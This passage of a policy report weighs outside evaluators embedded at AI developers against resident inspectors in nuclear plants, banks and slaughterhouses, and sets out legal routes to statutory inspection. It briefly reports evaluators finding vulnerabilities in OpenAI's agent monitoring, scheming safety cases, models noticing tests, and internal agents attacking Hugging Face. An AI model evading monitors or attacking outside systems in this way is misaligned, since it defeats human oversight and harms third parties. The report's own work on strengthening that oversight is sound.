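By early December both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to keep their promises. Most of what the public knows about the contracts comes from announcements and press reports.

| Developer and evaluator | Arrangement | Published work since September |
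| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff from October, with ongoing access | Reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report |
| Anthropic and Faculty | A partnership announced in September, to include red-teaming and tests of safeguards | None known |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Two people for three weeks | A report on OpenAI's internal monitoring |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | None known |
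| OpenAI and Goodfire | An agreement in November to study models' internal workings | None known |

METR published its reviews of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and 5 November. One covered misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other covered the risks of automating AI research. The reviews are useful checks on Anthropic's reasoning, but they start from a document that Anthropic wrote before the six evaluators arrived. They do not provide the regular account of what happens inside the company that a continuous assessment might produce.

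The report on OpenAI, published on 22 October, is closer to Rein's work in March. The two evaluators tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. Two competing developers have now let METR attack their internal monitoring for three weeks and publish an account, which suggests that Anthropic's pilot did not depend on one unusually willing company.

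The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of evaluators, has set minimum conditions for such work. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or rewards that depend on the result. The July investigation at OpenAI would have failed the condition on editorial control because OpenAI had broad rights to redact. Faculty, whose owner sells services based on Claude, may struggle to meet the condition on commercial ties.

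### The auditor in the White House accord

The White House accord also promises scrutiny by outside auditors, whom the companies had not yet put in place in early December. Their deadline is the end of 2026, but it is not legally binding. The committee that will oversee the checks has another month after that to hold its first meeting, so an auditor could work for weeks before the committee meets.

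An auditor and an embedded evaluator may do different jobs. An auditor under the accord, like the auditors that Illinois requires, could check a developer's policies and records without trying to defeat its monitoring. Rein tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring but did not check whether the company kept its wider promises. A developer with both an auditor and an embedded evaluator would be under better scrutiny than one with only one of them. If the companies give the title of auditor to evaluators they already host, the accord will have added little beyond a deadline.

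### Two designs for embedded evaluation

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the proposal by Charnock and colleagues on 21 September. Apollo Research published its own principles nine days later. Both want evaluators to stay at the company, with about the same access as employees. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with special investigations after serious incidents. It would accept periodic visits only as a stopgap, such as when there are too few evaluators. Apollo Research calls for "persistent, deep access".

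The designs differ in where an evaluation begins, and GovAI's starts with parts of the company's work. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the developer monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout training and use. Evaluators would get information by default, and the developer would have to give reasons for refusing a request.

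Under Apollo's design, embedded evaluators would start with the developer's claims. A developer that says its model is safe to use has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Apollo identifies four claims that every safety case about scheming must make, and the evaluators would try to verify them. Readers could then see clearly which claims were verified, but the evaluation could miss a danger that the developer's claims don't cover. GovAI's design is better suited to unexpected problems because evaluators may follow a lead from one system to another, but it may be harder to say when they have looked enough.

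Apollo has also proposed giving evaluators access to the most sensitive material in stages. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators could first supply tests for a developer to run on its own checkpoints, and only later inspect the training process directly. The tests could run during training, so they need not delay a release. A developer nervous about admitting outsiders might accept this first step, although evaluators would have to rely on it to run the tests honestly.

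Both designs require public reports. GovAI asks for a detailed one at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors but make only narrow cuts. It would then publish a reply explaining which recommendations it accepted, when it would act on them and why it rejected any others. GovAI recommends that developers guarantee not to block publication of the findings, though it also discusses an exit clause that would let them do so, which might attract reluctant companies.

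GovAI also describes what should happen when a finding is too serious to wait for the next report. Evaluators would first tell a named senior employee responsible for safety. If the response was inadequate, they would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. As a last resort, they would go to a government body, though GovAI admits that developers may resist this while the arrangement is voluntary. Apollo's framework centres on public reporting. A failed claim would reach ministers and journalists as well as the board, but only after the report came out.

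Apollo Research would do such work itself and already has an agreement with OpenAI, so it stands to gain if its principles become normal practice. It argues that specialists can build up enough expertise in scheming only if many developers invite them, which is plausible but would also bring Apollo more clients. GovAI has no such business, so the fact that it shares Apollo's view on access and duration carries some weight. GovAI's view is not wholly independent, because Hobbhahn and Rein both commented on its draft.

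### What a public mandate would add

At Anthropic and OpenAI, METR's evaluators attacked live monitoring systems, questioned the engineers who ran them, and were on site investigating a serious incident 16 days after the period they studied had ended. No government body is publicly known to have done the same. METR worked by invitation and under contract, which required no new law.

METR can work only inside companies that invite it, so the public may learn least about the developers with the most to hide. A company can also let the contract expire when it expects problems with an upcoming model. A legal right of access could cover every developer above a certain size and would not depend on their continued consent.

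A public mandate would also make someone responsible for acting on findings. METR has no duty to explain to a parliament why it missed a danger, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a legal duty to follow its advice. A government body can answer for its work in public and may know secrets about weapons or foreign hackers that help it judge how serious a weakness is. Private evaluators could still do the testing and report the most serious findings to the government body, which would preserve much of their speed and skill.

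If the team at Anthropic found a grave danger and the company declined to deal with it, the team could appeal to the board, publish whatever the redaction terms allowed, or rely on the legal protection for whistleblowers. If the team told the British institute or the American center, neither could order Anthropic to act. The EU's AI Office could investigate and require changes to a model on sale in Europe, but the evaluators' confidentiality agreement might prevent them from telling the office what they had seen.

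## Resident inspectors in other industries

Public officials work on site at American nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses. Their agencies can order the companies to act, and the companies can't end the arrangement by letting a contract expire. Nuclear power has some of the most detailed public rules for on-site officials, so it is the best example of how a permanent presence works from day to day.

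### How nuclear plants got resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and oversees civilian reactors in the United States. In the early 1970s, inspectors travelled to the plants from regional offices. They spent so little time on site that, according to an NRC staff paper from later that decade, they had to place "considerable confidence" in the operator's records. In a two-year trial that began in 1974, two inspectors lived near the reactors and covered two sites each. The staff concluded that this made better use of an inspector's time.

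The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and sent residents to 20 sites the following year. The programme was therefore already running when Three Mile Island partially melted down in March 1979, though people often credit it to that accident. The accident at first slowed the programme, because the agency moved staff to the emergency. By that September the NRC had 40 residents in place, nine short of its goal. It planned to have 174 by the end of fiscal 1981, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By that year it had residents at every operating plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

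The programme aimed to learn more about conditions at the plants, check operators' claims independently, and respond faster to accidents. In a later review, the NRC (1997) wrote that there had been concern from the start about whether inspectors who saw the same plant staff every day would stay objective.

### Access, hours and pay

Each operating plant has at least two residents, and sites with several reactors may have more. They check that valves close and that pumps and emergency power supplies work. They are generalists, and specialists from the regional offices visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection.

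Resident inspectors' right of access comes from section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations. The operator must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the usual requirements for security and radiation safety. The NRC added the comparison with employees after commenters on the draft rule recommended it. The comparison makes disputes easy to settle, because the operator must let inspectors into any area that is open to the plant's staff.

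The operator must also provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector, according to the NRC. The NRC suggests 250 square feet and supplies its own furniture. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

Two people can't watch a plant that runs day and night. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets out how residents at certain nuclear fuel factories should cover the off-hours. Each should spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting late at night, at weekends or on holidays, and should avoid a predictable pattern. That minimum covers little more than 1% of the roughly 4,300 night and weekend hours in a year, so the visits are useful mostly because staff don't know when one will happen. A factory with a single resident may also go without an inspector for up to ten working days in a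 row, a limit that was six until June 2025.

The NRC employs the resident inspectors and bills the operator for their inspection time. Operators pay for inspection, as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors, but they can't choose or replace the inspector or negotiate the price.

### What a resident can order

A resident can go almost anywhere, read the plant's records and question its staff, but has little power to give orders. If a safety pump fails a test, the resident tells the plant's managers, who often repair the pump without argument. If they refuse, the resident reports to a supervisor at the NRC. NRC managers oversee the decision on how serious the problem is and whether to penalise the operator, according to the agency's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*. In serious cases, senior officials can fine the operator or order it to shut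 down the reactor, immediately if safety requires it.

Keeping these decisions away from the site helps the NRC treat plants consistently and protects operators from an inspector who has quarrelled with them. It also helps residents stay on working terms with the plant's staff. But a warning has to pass through several people who have not seen the problem, and any of them may take it less seriously than the resident did.

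### Keeping inspectors objective

The NRC defines objectivity as freedom "from both partiality and antagonism" towards the operator. Antagonism matters because an inspector who dislikes a company can also misjudge it. Managers are to watch each permanently assigned inspector at work at least once a year where practicable. They check, for example, whether the inspector verifies what the operator says, and they record their view in the inspector's annual review. Residents also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, which lets them compare it with their own plant.

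Residents must also leave a plant after a set number of years. In September 2025 the NRC raised that limit from seven years to ten because it had trouble filling the posts (NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025)). There is no limit on the total years someone can work as a resident at different plants. The extension keeps experienced people in place, but the NRC accepted a greater risk of over-familiarity because it was short of staff, not because it had found the risk to be smaller.

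That shortage has worsened. An NRC commissioner told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports. Many of those who left were senior experts.

The agency is also inspecting less. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, described an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40% without affecting the resident inspectors. The commission later approved a smaller inspection programme that still assumes at least two residents per site. In 2025 it had already begun guiding inspectors to check the minimum number of items a procedure allows, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A plant may therefore have as many residents as before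 but fewer specialists to call on.

The NRC defends the cuts by saying that some inspections used a lot of resources and produced very few findings. The low number of findings could mean that the inspections were unnecessary, or that operators took care because they knew somebody would check. In the second case, findings will increase only after the damage has begun.

### Banks, slaughterhouses and nuclear safeguards

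Banking supervisors station much larger teams at the biggest American banks. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. The law lets these examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and Charnock and colleagues cite it as a precedent for AI. JPMorgan still lost about $6 billion that year on trades made from its London office. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had given the OCC incomplete and misleading information about the trades. Examiners also keep most of their conclusions secret, including the rating they give each bank, so depositors can't learn much from their presence.

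Meat inspectors have the most immediate power. American law requires federal inspection of cattle, pigs and sheep before slaughter and of every carcass afterwards. A plant can't sell the meat without the government's mark of inspection, so the slaughter line can't run without an inspector. Inspectors can also withhold the mark or stop the line. This works because many of their decisions are narrow and concern a particular animal, and if an inspector is wrong, the company loses a carcass or an hour's production. Inspectors can still miss what happens out of their sight. In 2008 a secretly filmed video showed workers at a California plant forcing sick cows to stand so that the animals would pass inspection. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef.

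International nuclear safeguards give the inspected party more control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It relies mainly on visits, cameras, seals and records, and keeps inspectors permanently at very few sites. The agency proposes each inspector by name, and the country can refuse that person or withdraw its consent later. In September 2023 Iran weakened inspections without ending them by withdrawing its consent for several inspectors. The agency's director said this had removed about a third of its most experienced people for work in Iran.

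| Setting | Usual presence | What inspectors can do on the spot | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American nuclear plants | At least two residents | Enter, question, record problems and report them | Operators, through fees to the NRC |
| Largest American banks | Teams of up to several dozen | Examine records, question staff and demand explanations | Banks, through fees to their supervisors |
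| American slaughterhouses | An inspector whenever the plant slaughters | Withhold the mark of inspection or stop the line | Taxpayers, with plants paying for overtime |
| International nuclear safeguards | Mostly visits, with cameras and seals | Measure, take samples and report to the IAEA | Member states of the IAEA |

### What happened when the supervisors left

Inspectors' effect is hard to measure because agencies send more inspectors to the companies they worry about most, so a simple comparison could make inspection look harmful. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) describes a case in which supervision collapsed for reasons unrelated to the banks.

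In September 1983 the office supervising thrifts (savings and loan associations, which lent mostly to home buyers) in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had a better airport. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two field supervisors were left for almost 500 thrifts, and oversight stayed weak for about two years. The rules did not change, so researchers could compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move.

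The thrifts that had lost their supervisors raised the share of their assets in risky property loans by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than other thrifts did, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. This was a large risk for institutions whose capital averaged about 3.5% of assets. They also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting methods that made their capital look stronger than it was. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive inspection, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

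Falling oil prices, which hurt the same region in those years, do not appear to explain the result. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the loss of supervision caused 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

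This is strong evidence that companies behave differently when nobody is checking. However, the supervisors who left had visited thrifts rather than being stationed at them, and they could press a thrift's board to correct a problem. The study therefore measures the effect of losing scrutiny backed by authority. Because supervision almost disappeared, the study also can't show how much a third or fourth inspector would add at a nuclear plant.

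Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that share a district with bigger ones. The loans of the more closely supervised banks were less risky and their results were steadier, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less. More supervision thus seems to help even when banks are already supervised.

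### Two examiners, one bank

Different examiners can rate the same bank differently. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have alternated at many state-chartered American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings the two kinds of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

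Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which depend most on the examiner's judgement. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, which suggests the federal examiners were not simply too harsh.

The researchers found no evidence that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. The examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. An inspector can therefore favour a company out of concern that a tough decision could hurt the town, without seeking any personal gain.

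State supervisors disputed the findings, and one critic pointed out that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, whose examiners compared favourably with the states'. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* notes that the ratings are confidential, so outsiders could not have done the study without colleagues who had access to them. That explains why the Federal Reserve researchers were involved, but they still had a conflict of interest. The fixed examination schedule is a better defence of the findings, because nobody could choose which examiner examined a bank in a bad year.

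### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC resident inspectors worked at the plant.

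Inspectors had known of some of the signs, but nobody connected them. Boric acid had collected on the lid, and filters in the building clogged and needed replacing unusually often. Inspectors and engineers tended to think that dry deposits on a hot lid would do little harm, so the residents had access to the evidence but lacked the specialist knowledge to understand it.

Residents could now find it harder to connect such signs, because the NRC tells managers to make sure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. The instruction protects operators from a long list of trivial complaints, but several minor issues together may be the first evidence of a major one.

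The NRC also had enough authority to act sooner. In 2001, after cracks appeared at similar reactors, its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. Managers let the plant run until mid-February 2002 instead. The operator later accepted responsibility for false statements its employees had made to the NRC during that period, and paid $28 million. Better-trained residents might have caught the corrosion, but the case also shows that the power to close a plant does little good if officials hesitate to use it or rely on false information.

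### Deference at the New York Fed

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. His 2009 report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors and who softened their findings until everyone could agree on them. Some people he interviewed said that examiners stationed at banks became too deferential to the bankers. One recalled that within three weeks of starting the job, they saw signs of capture, in which an overseer starts to serve those it oversees.

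Part of the reason was practical. No bank could send the New York examiners away, and they had a legal right to information, but they needed bankers' help to find and understand it. Some avoided confrontation to keep that help. A METR team working at a developer by invitation has a similar reason to be polite.

Beim relied on interviews with people looking back on a disaster, and he had no comparison group. His report is good evidence that staff saw deference around them, but it can't show how much of that deference came from working inside the banks. Examiners who fear their own superiors would also be timid if they worked outside the banks, so moving them would not have solved that part of the problem.

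### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. These employees remain on the company's payroll while they check for the government that a design meets the rules. The FAA used this system for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

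In both crashes, software that could push the plane's nose down acted on a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials did not fully understand the change. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees working for the FAA had known of some problems but had not reported them. It also cited a 2016 survey in which about two in five respondents had perceived undue pressure from the company.

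Boeing's employees were close to the work and had the expertise that the residents at Davis-Besse lacked, but they depended on the company they were checking. There is still a reasonable case for delegation. The FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and flying became far safer during the decades when it delegated such work. But an agency that delegates needs enough experts of its own to notice when a routine design change has become dangerous.

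The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks since 1991 to test the guards at nuclear plants. Under changes approved in April 2026, plant operators will conduct these exercises themselves, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC says it will keep some control. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that self-inspection had helped to hide safety problems before the Fukushima disaster.

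### What would carry over to AI laboratories

Several features of these systems could carry over to AI laboratories. A public agency can employ the inspectors at the company's expense, give them the same access as the company's staff, and leave the decision to halt an activity to officials elsewhere. The supervision studies suggest that companies would take more care if they expected someone to check. The failures suggest that inspectors in a laboratory would need specialist support and superiors willing to act on bad news.

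One difference is that AI systems change faster than nuclear reactors. American reactors are about 42 years old on average, and a resident inspector has years to learn how a plant looks and sounds when it is working normally. At an AI developer, models and agents' permissions change so often that experience of last year's systems would soon lose its value. The 737 MAX is a closer comparison in this respect, because the danger came from a software change made after officials had looked at an earlier version.

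A reactor also stays in one place, whereas a developer's model may run in several data centres while its engineers work in another city. A resident inspector at headquarters might therefore never be near the computers. This matters less than at a power plant because the inspector can follow much of the work on a screen, but the right of access has to cover systems as well as buildings.

Nuclear inspectors can compare many of their measurements with a limit written into the plant's licence. If water leaks through the wall of the reactor vessel, for example, the operator must shut the reactor down. AI has few such limits. Two good evaluators could watch the same model recognise that it was being tested and disagree about whether the model was safe to use. Public officials can supervise banks without clear limits for everything, but bank examiners differed most on the quality of management,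 where they had to use their judgement. Most of an AI inspector's findings might also depend on judgement.

Nuclear operators and banks also accept inspectors as a condition of operating. A reactor needs a licence and a bank needs a charter, and the government can suspend or revoke either. Governments can inspect unlicensed businesses too. American workplace safety officials, for example, can enter ordinary factories, although they need a warrant if the owner refuses. But an unlicensed business has no document that sets out its duties and that it could lose by breaching them. No American developer needs a federal licence to train a frontier model, so the government would have no licence to suspend if a resident inspector reported that a developer had ignored its own safety policy.

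## What a permanent government presence inside AI laboratories would require

If AI developers do not need a licence, a government cannot threaten to suspend one when a developer wants inspectors to leave. To keep them there, the government would need a contract, a new licensing requirement, or a law that gives officials a right to enter.

### Contract, licence or right of entry

A contract would be the fastest way to set up a permanent presence because it needs no new law, but a developer could decline to sign one. The British institute and the American center already test models by agreement, and either could ask for desks like those METR has at Anthropic. Either could also ask for a three-year term and a public explanation from any developer that ends the arrangement early.

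A licensing law would bar companies from training frontier models without a licence, and could make admitting officials a condition of holding one. A company that turned officials away would then risk its whole business. But officials would have to decide who deserves a licence, and if they were slow, a new company might run out of money while it waited.

Registration is a lighter version of this. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to pay a fee and file a yearly statement of who owns them and where they work before they could develop or operate a frontier model, but they would not need anyone's approval. Congress could also require registered developers to admit inspectors, without having officials choose who may train a model.

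A statutory right of entry would cover every developer that meets the law's definition, including any that never registered. In the United States, however, the Constitution limits what officials can do without a warrant.

### Inspection without a warrant in the United States

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector with no warrant and no complaint to investigate asked to inspect an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned him away. The Supreme Court sided with Barlow in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but it made this kind of warrant easy to get. The agency can get one without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria.

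In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen vehicles. It applied an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect inspections. The Court set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit when, where and what officials may search.

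The Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could face immediate arrest. The Court struck down the rule because hoteliers had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. It also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard.

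It is doubtful whether frontier AI would be the fifth. Federal law barely regulates it, and most of what developers do looks like ordinary office work. But in a 1981 case about mines, the Court declined to require a long history of regulation, observing that new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could otherwise never qualify. A detailed law on frontier AI might therefore help create the exception it needs, but Congress would take a risk by relying on this.

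A law could avoid the question by involving judges. If a developer refused to open a door or hand over a document, the agency would go to a judge, and the developer would face fines only if it disobeyed the judge's order. *Patel* allows police who suspect tampering to guard a hotel register until the hearing, and an AI law could similarly require a developer to preserve its logs from the moment an official asks for them. Placing the same number of officials at every developer above a fixed size should satisfy the requirement for a neutral plan.

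A warrant normally covers one inspection, not years of residence, so the basic duty to host officials would still have to come from a licence or registration. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) also supports this approach. California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the Court ruled that this took the farmers' property, for which the state must pay. The Court added that governments can generally make reasonable safety inspections a condition of a licence, permit or registration, citing inspections of nuclear material as an example.

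### What a British Act would have to provide

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament has more freedom. Since 1974, health and safety inspectors have been able to enter workplaces without a warrant at any reasonable time, or at any time if they believe the situation is dangerous. They can also copy documents and require people to answer questions. Parliament was more cautious with the Online Safety Act 2023, under which the enforcer, Ofcom, generally has to give seven days' notice or get a warrant before entering.

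Judges can still declare an Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, whose protection of the home can extend to business premises. An AI law would be safer from challenge if it named the companies it covers, stated the purpose of an inspection and gave the developer a quick appeal. It would also need to protect legally privileged documents and make obstruction an offence.

SCL reports that the Commons business committee has asked for statutory access to models, but a right to test a model may not include a right to sit with the people training it. An Act would have to grant access to buildings, staff and internal systems separately. It should also cover any system that staff can reach from the building, because the computers may be abroad.

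### Laboratories in other countries

A government can't send inspectors into another country without that country's consent. British officials could use a right of entry at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, but not at OpenAI's in San Francisco. The UK Supreme Court has also limited British demands for documents held abroad, ruling in 2021 that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel an American company with no fixed place of business in Britain to hand them over.

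A government can instead make inspection a condition of selling in its market. The US Food and Drug Administration can't compel an Indian drug factory to admit its inspectors, but it can keep the factory's products out of the United States if the owner refuses. Britain could set the same condition for AI models, but it would have no leverage over a model that the developer wasn't offering there, as with Mythos 5.1.

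Officials can also work abroad by agreement, as American border officers do when they check passengers at Dublin airport. Britain and the United States could each include a few of the other's inspectors in their teams, which would reduce duplication and give Britain some insight into the American laboratories. But the American government could end the arrangement, and its 2026 dispute with Britain over unreleased models suggests that it might. Even this kind of agreement seems unlikely for laboratories in China.

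### Rights on site

Nuclear inspectors have the same access as ordinary plant employees. That standard would be too weak in an AI laboratory, where many employees can't access the most sensitive models. Charnock and colleagues suggest instead matching the access of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers.

Officials would need to read the records of training runs, the transcripts of internal agents and the alerts from the company's monitoring, and to run tests on unreleased models. They should not be able to change a training run or the monitoring system, since a mistake could cause the sort of accident the inspection is meant to prevent. When officials want to test a live safeguard by attacking it, a designated engineer could supervise the test but not veto it.

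Officials should be able to speak to staff in private, and staff need protection when they do. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. American rules forbid nuclear operators from punishing workers for talking to the regulator. An AI law could include the same protection and void any contract term that prevents such conversations. Former employees told the Commons committee that contracts and financial penalties can discourage people from raising concerns.

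An official can surprise staff by walking into a control room unannounced, but opening a file on a company laptop leaves a record that managers may see. If they notice three searches for the same experiment, they can infer what the official suspects. Security staff need a record of who opened which files in case of theft, but the law could require the company to let only a small security team read it.

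If the company refuses a request, it should have to give its reasons in writing that day, so that a judge can settle the dispute quickly. The fine also has to be large enough to deter refusals. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million a day for refusing an evaluator access. Over a year this comes to $365 million, or about 22% of revenue for the smallest company the duty would cover. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would lose less than 1%, so a fine set as a percentage of revenue would work better.

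### Keeping the company's secrets

Officials with this access would know things that competitors would pay a great deal to learn. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. British law would need an addition, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 covers subjects such as defence and intelligence but not commercial information as such. In other fields, Parliament has created separate offences for officials who reveal what they learn about businesses.

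Freedom-of-information laws pose a limited threat to developers' secrets. The American law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Britain's has a similar exemption, but officials must usually weigh it against the public interest, so companies can't be sure of the outcome. The FRONTIER Act would exempt evaluators' reports altogether once the Commerce Department held them. The developer would publish a redacted version, and only the department, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of the redactions. A journalist who suspected a company of hiding something embarrassing could not. A law could protect secrets just as well while letting a judge examine disputed redactions if a member of the public asked.

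Security clearances help a government decide whether it can trust someone with state secrets, but they give a developer little information about whether an official hopes to work for its main competitor. An official who is to compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence will need a clearance. The checks can take months, so the agency would have to begin them well before it had a vacancy.

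Company-held devices reduce the risk of leaks because the material never leaves the developer's network. But officials have to write to their own agency, and they shouldn't draft a critical finding on a laptop the company controls. Each official could use two machines, one from the company for reading its material and one from the government for notes and reports. The law would then have to protect the right to take notes. In the separate yearly audits under the FRONTIER Act, developers could restrict note-taking, so an auditor who had read hundreds of documents might have to rely on memory.

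Limits on later employment matter too, because officials who change jobs still know the training methods they learned about. For a year after leaving the government, senior American bank examiners may not work for a bank they oversaw. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period for evaluators, set by contract. That may not work in California, where many developers are based, because the state voids most contracts that stop people from practising their profession. A federal statute could override that rule.

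A ban on former officials joining any frontier developer would protect secrets best, but few specialists would accept a public job that shut them out of much of their field for a year or two. A one-year ban on joining only the inspected company would be easier to accept, but it would protect secrets less well because officials could still join competitors, who would profit from them. The government could make a wider ban fairer by paying former officials while it lasts.

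### Report, escalate or stop

The weakest form of authority is a right to report, where the official writes down what is wrong and the developer decides what to do about it. This keeps relations friendly and works well when a company didn't know about a fault, but it fails when the company knows and has decided to accept the risk.

An official with a right to escalate can take the problem to someone who can give orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could immediately suspend the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then issue renewable final orders of up to 90 days. The developer could ask for a department hearing, but in most cases it couldn't challenge the provisional order in court before a final order replaced it.

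Anthropic has drafted a rival bill under which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by first persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to be imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping control, and threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers better against a careless or vindictive official. However, the bill also benefits Anthropic itself, and a judge with no technical training might take days to understand the evidence.

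Both bills concentrate on emergencies. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have more ways of making companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. For example, an order to extend monitoring to a neglected group of agents within two weeks would be far less burdensome than a suspension and might make one unnecessary.

An official on site may need the power to stop work alone. OpenAI's agents went from setting up their main message board to attacking Hugging Face in about three days, so a 72-hour referral could have arrived too late. British health and safety inspectors can issue a notice that halts a dangerous activity immediately, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the notice. An inspector at an AI laboratory could have a similar power to halt work for 24 hours, after which the work would resume unless a senior official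 extended the halt.

If a training run used 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each, mistakenly halting it for a day would waste $7.2 million, but the company could restart from its last checkpoint without losing the earlier work. Stopping a test in which agents have internet access would usually cost much less, and tests of that kind produced the accidents of 2026. It would therefore make sense to let officials halt such tests on their own authority but require a senior official's approval to stop a training run.

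### Staff and money

All the inputs in this rough estimate of staffing and cost are assumptions. Six developers with four officials each would require 24 posts. Allowing for holidays, illness, training and vacancies, each post needs about 1.5 people, or 36 staff in all. Another 18 at headquarters would provide specialist help, review findings and handle legal disputes, bringing the total to 54. At $300,000 each per year, including benefits and overheads, they would cost $16.2 million a year.

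| Assumptions | Staff | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four officials per developer, 18 staff at headquarters, $300,000 each | 54 | $16.2 million |
| The same staff at $500,000 each | 54 | $27 million |
| Two officials per developer | 36 | $10.8 million |
| Four per developer, with one of the posts covered day and night | 83 | $24.9 million |
| Ten per developer, with 45 staff at headquarters | 135 | $40.5 million |

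Even the smallest version would cost more than the American center's $10 million allocation. The basic version would cost about a fifth of the roughly $80 million a year that the British institute appears to receive, but it would need 54 people, more than half as many as the institute's staff of about 100. An early bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the American center from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would cover any version in the table, although Congress often provides less than it authorises.

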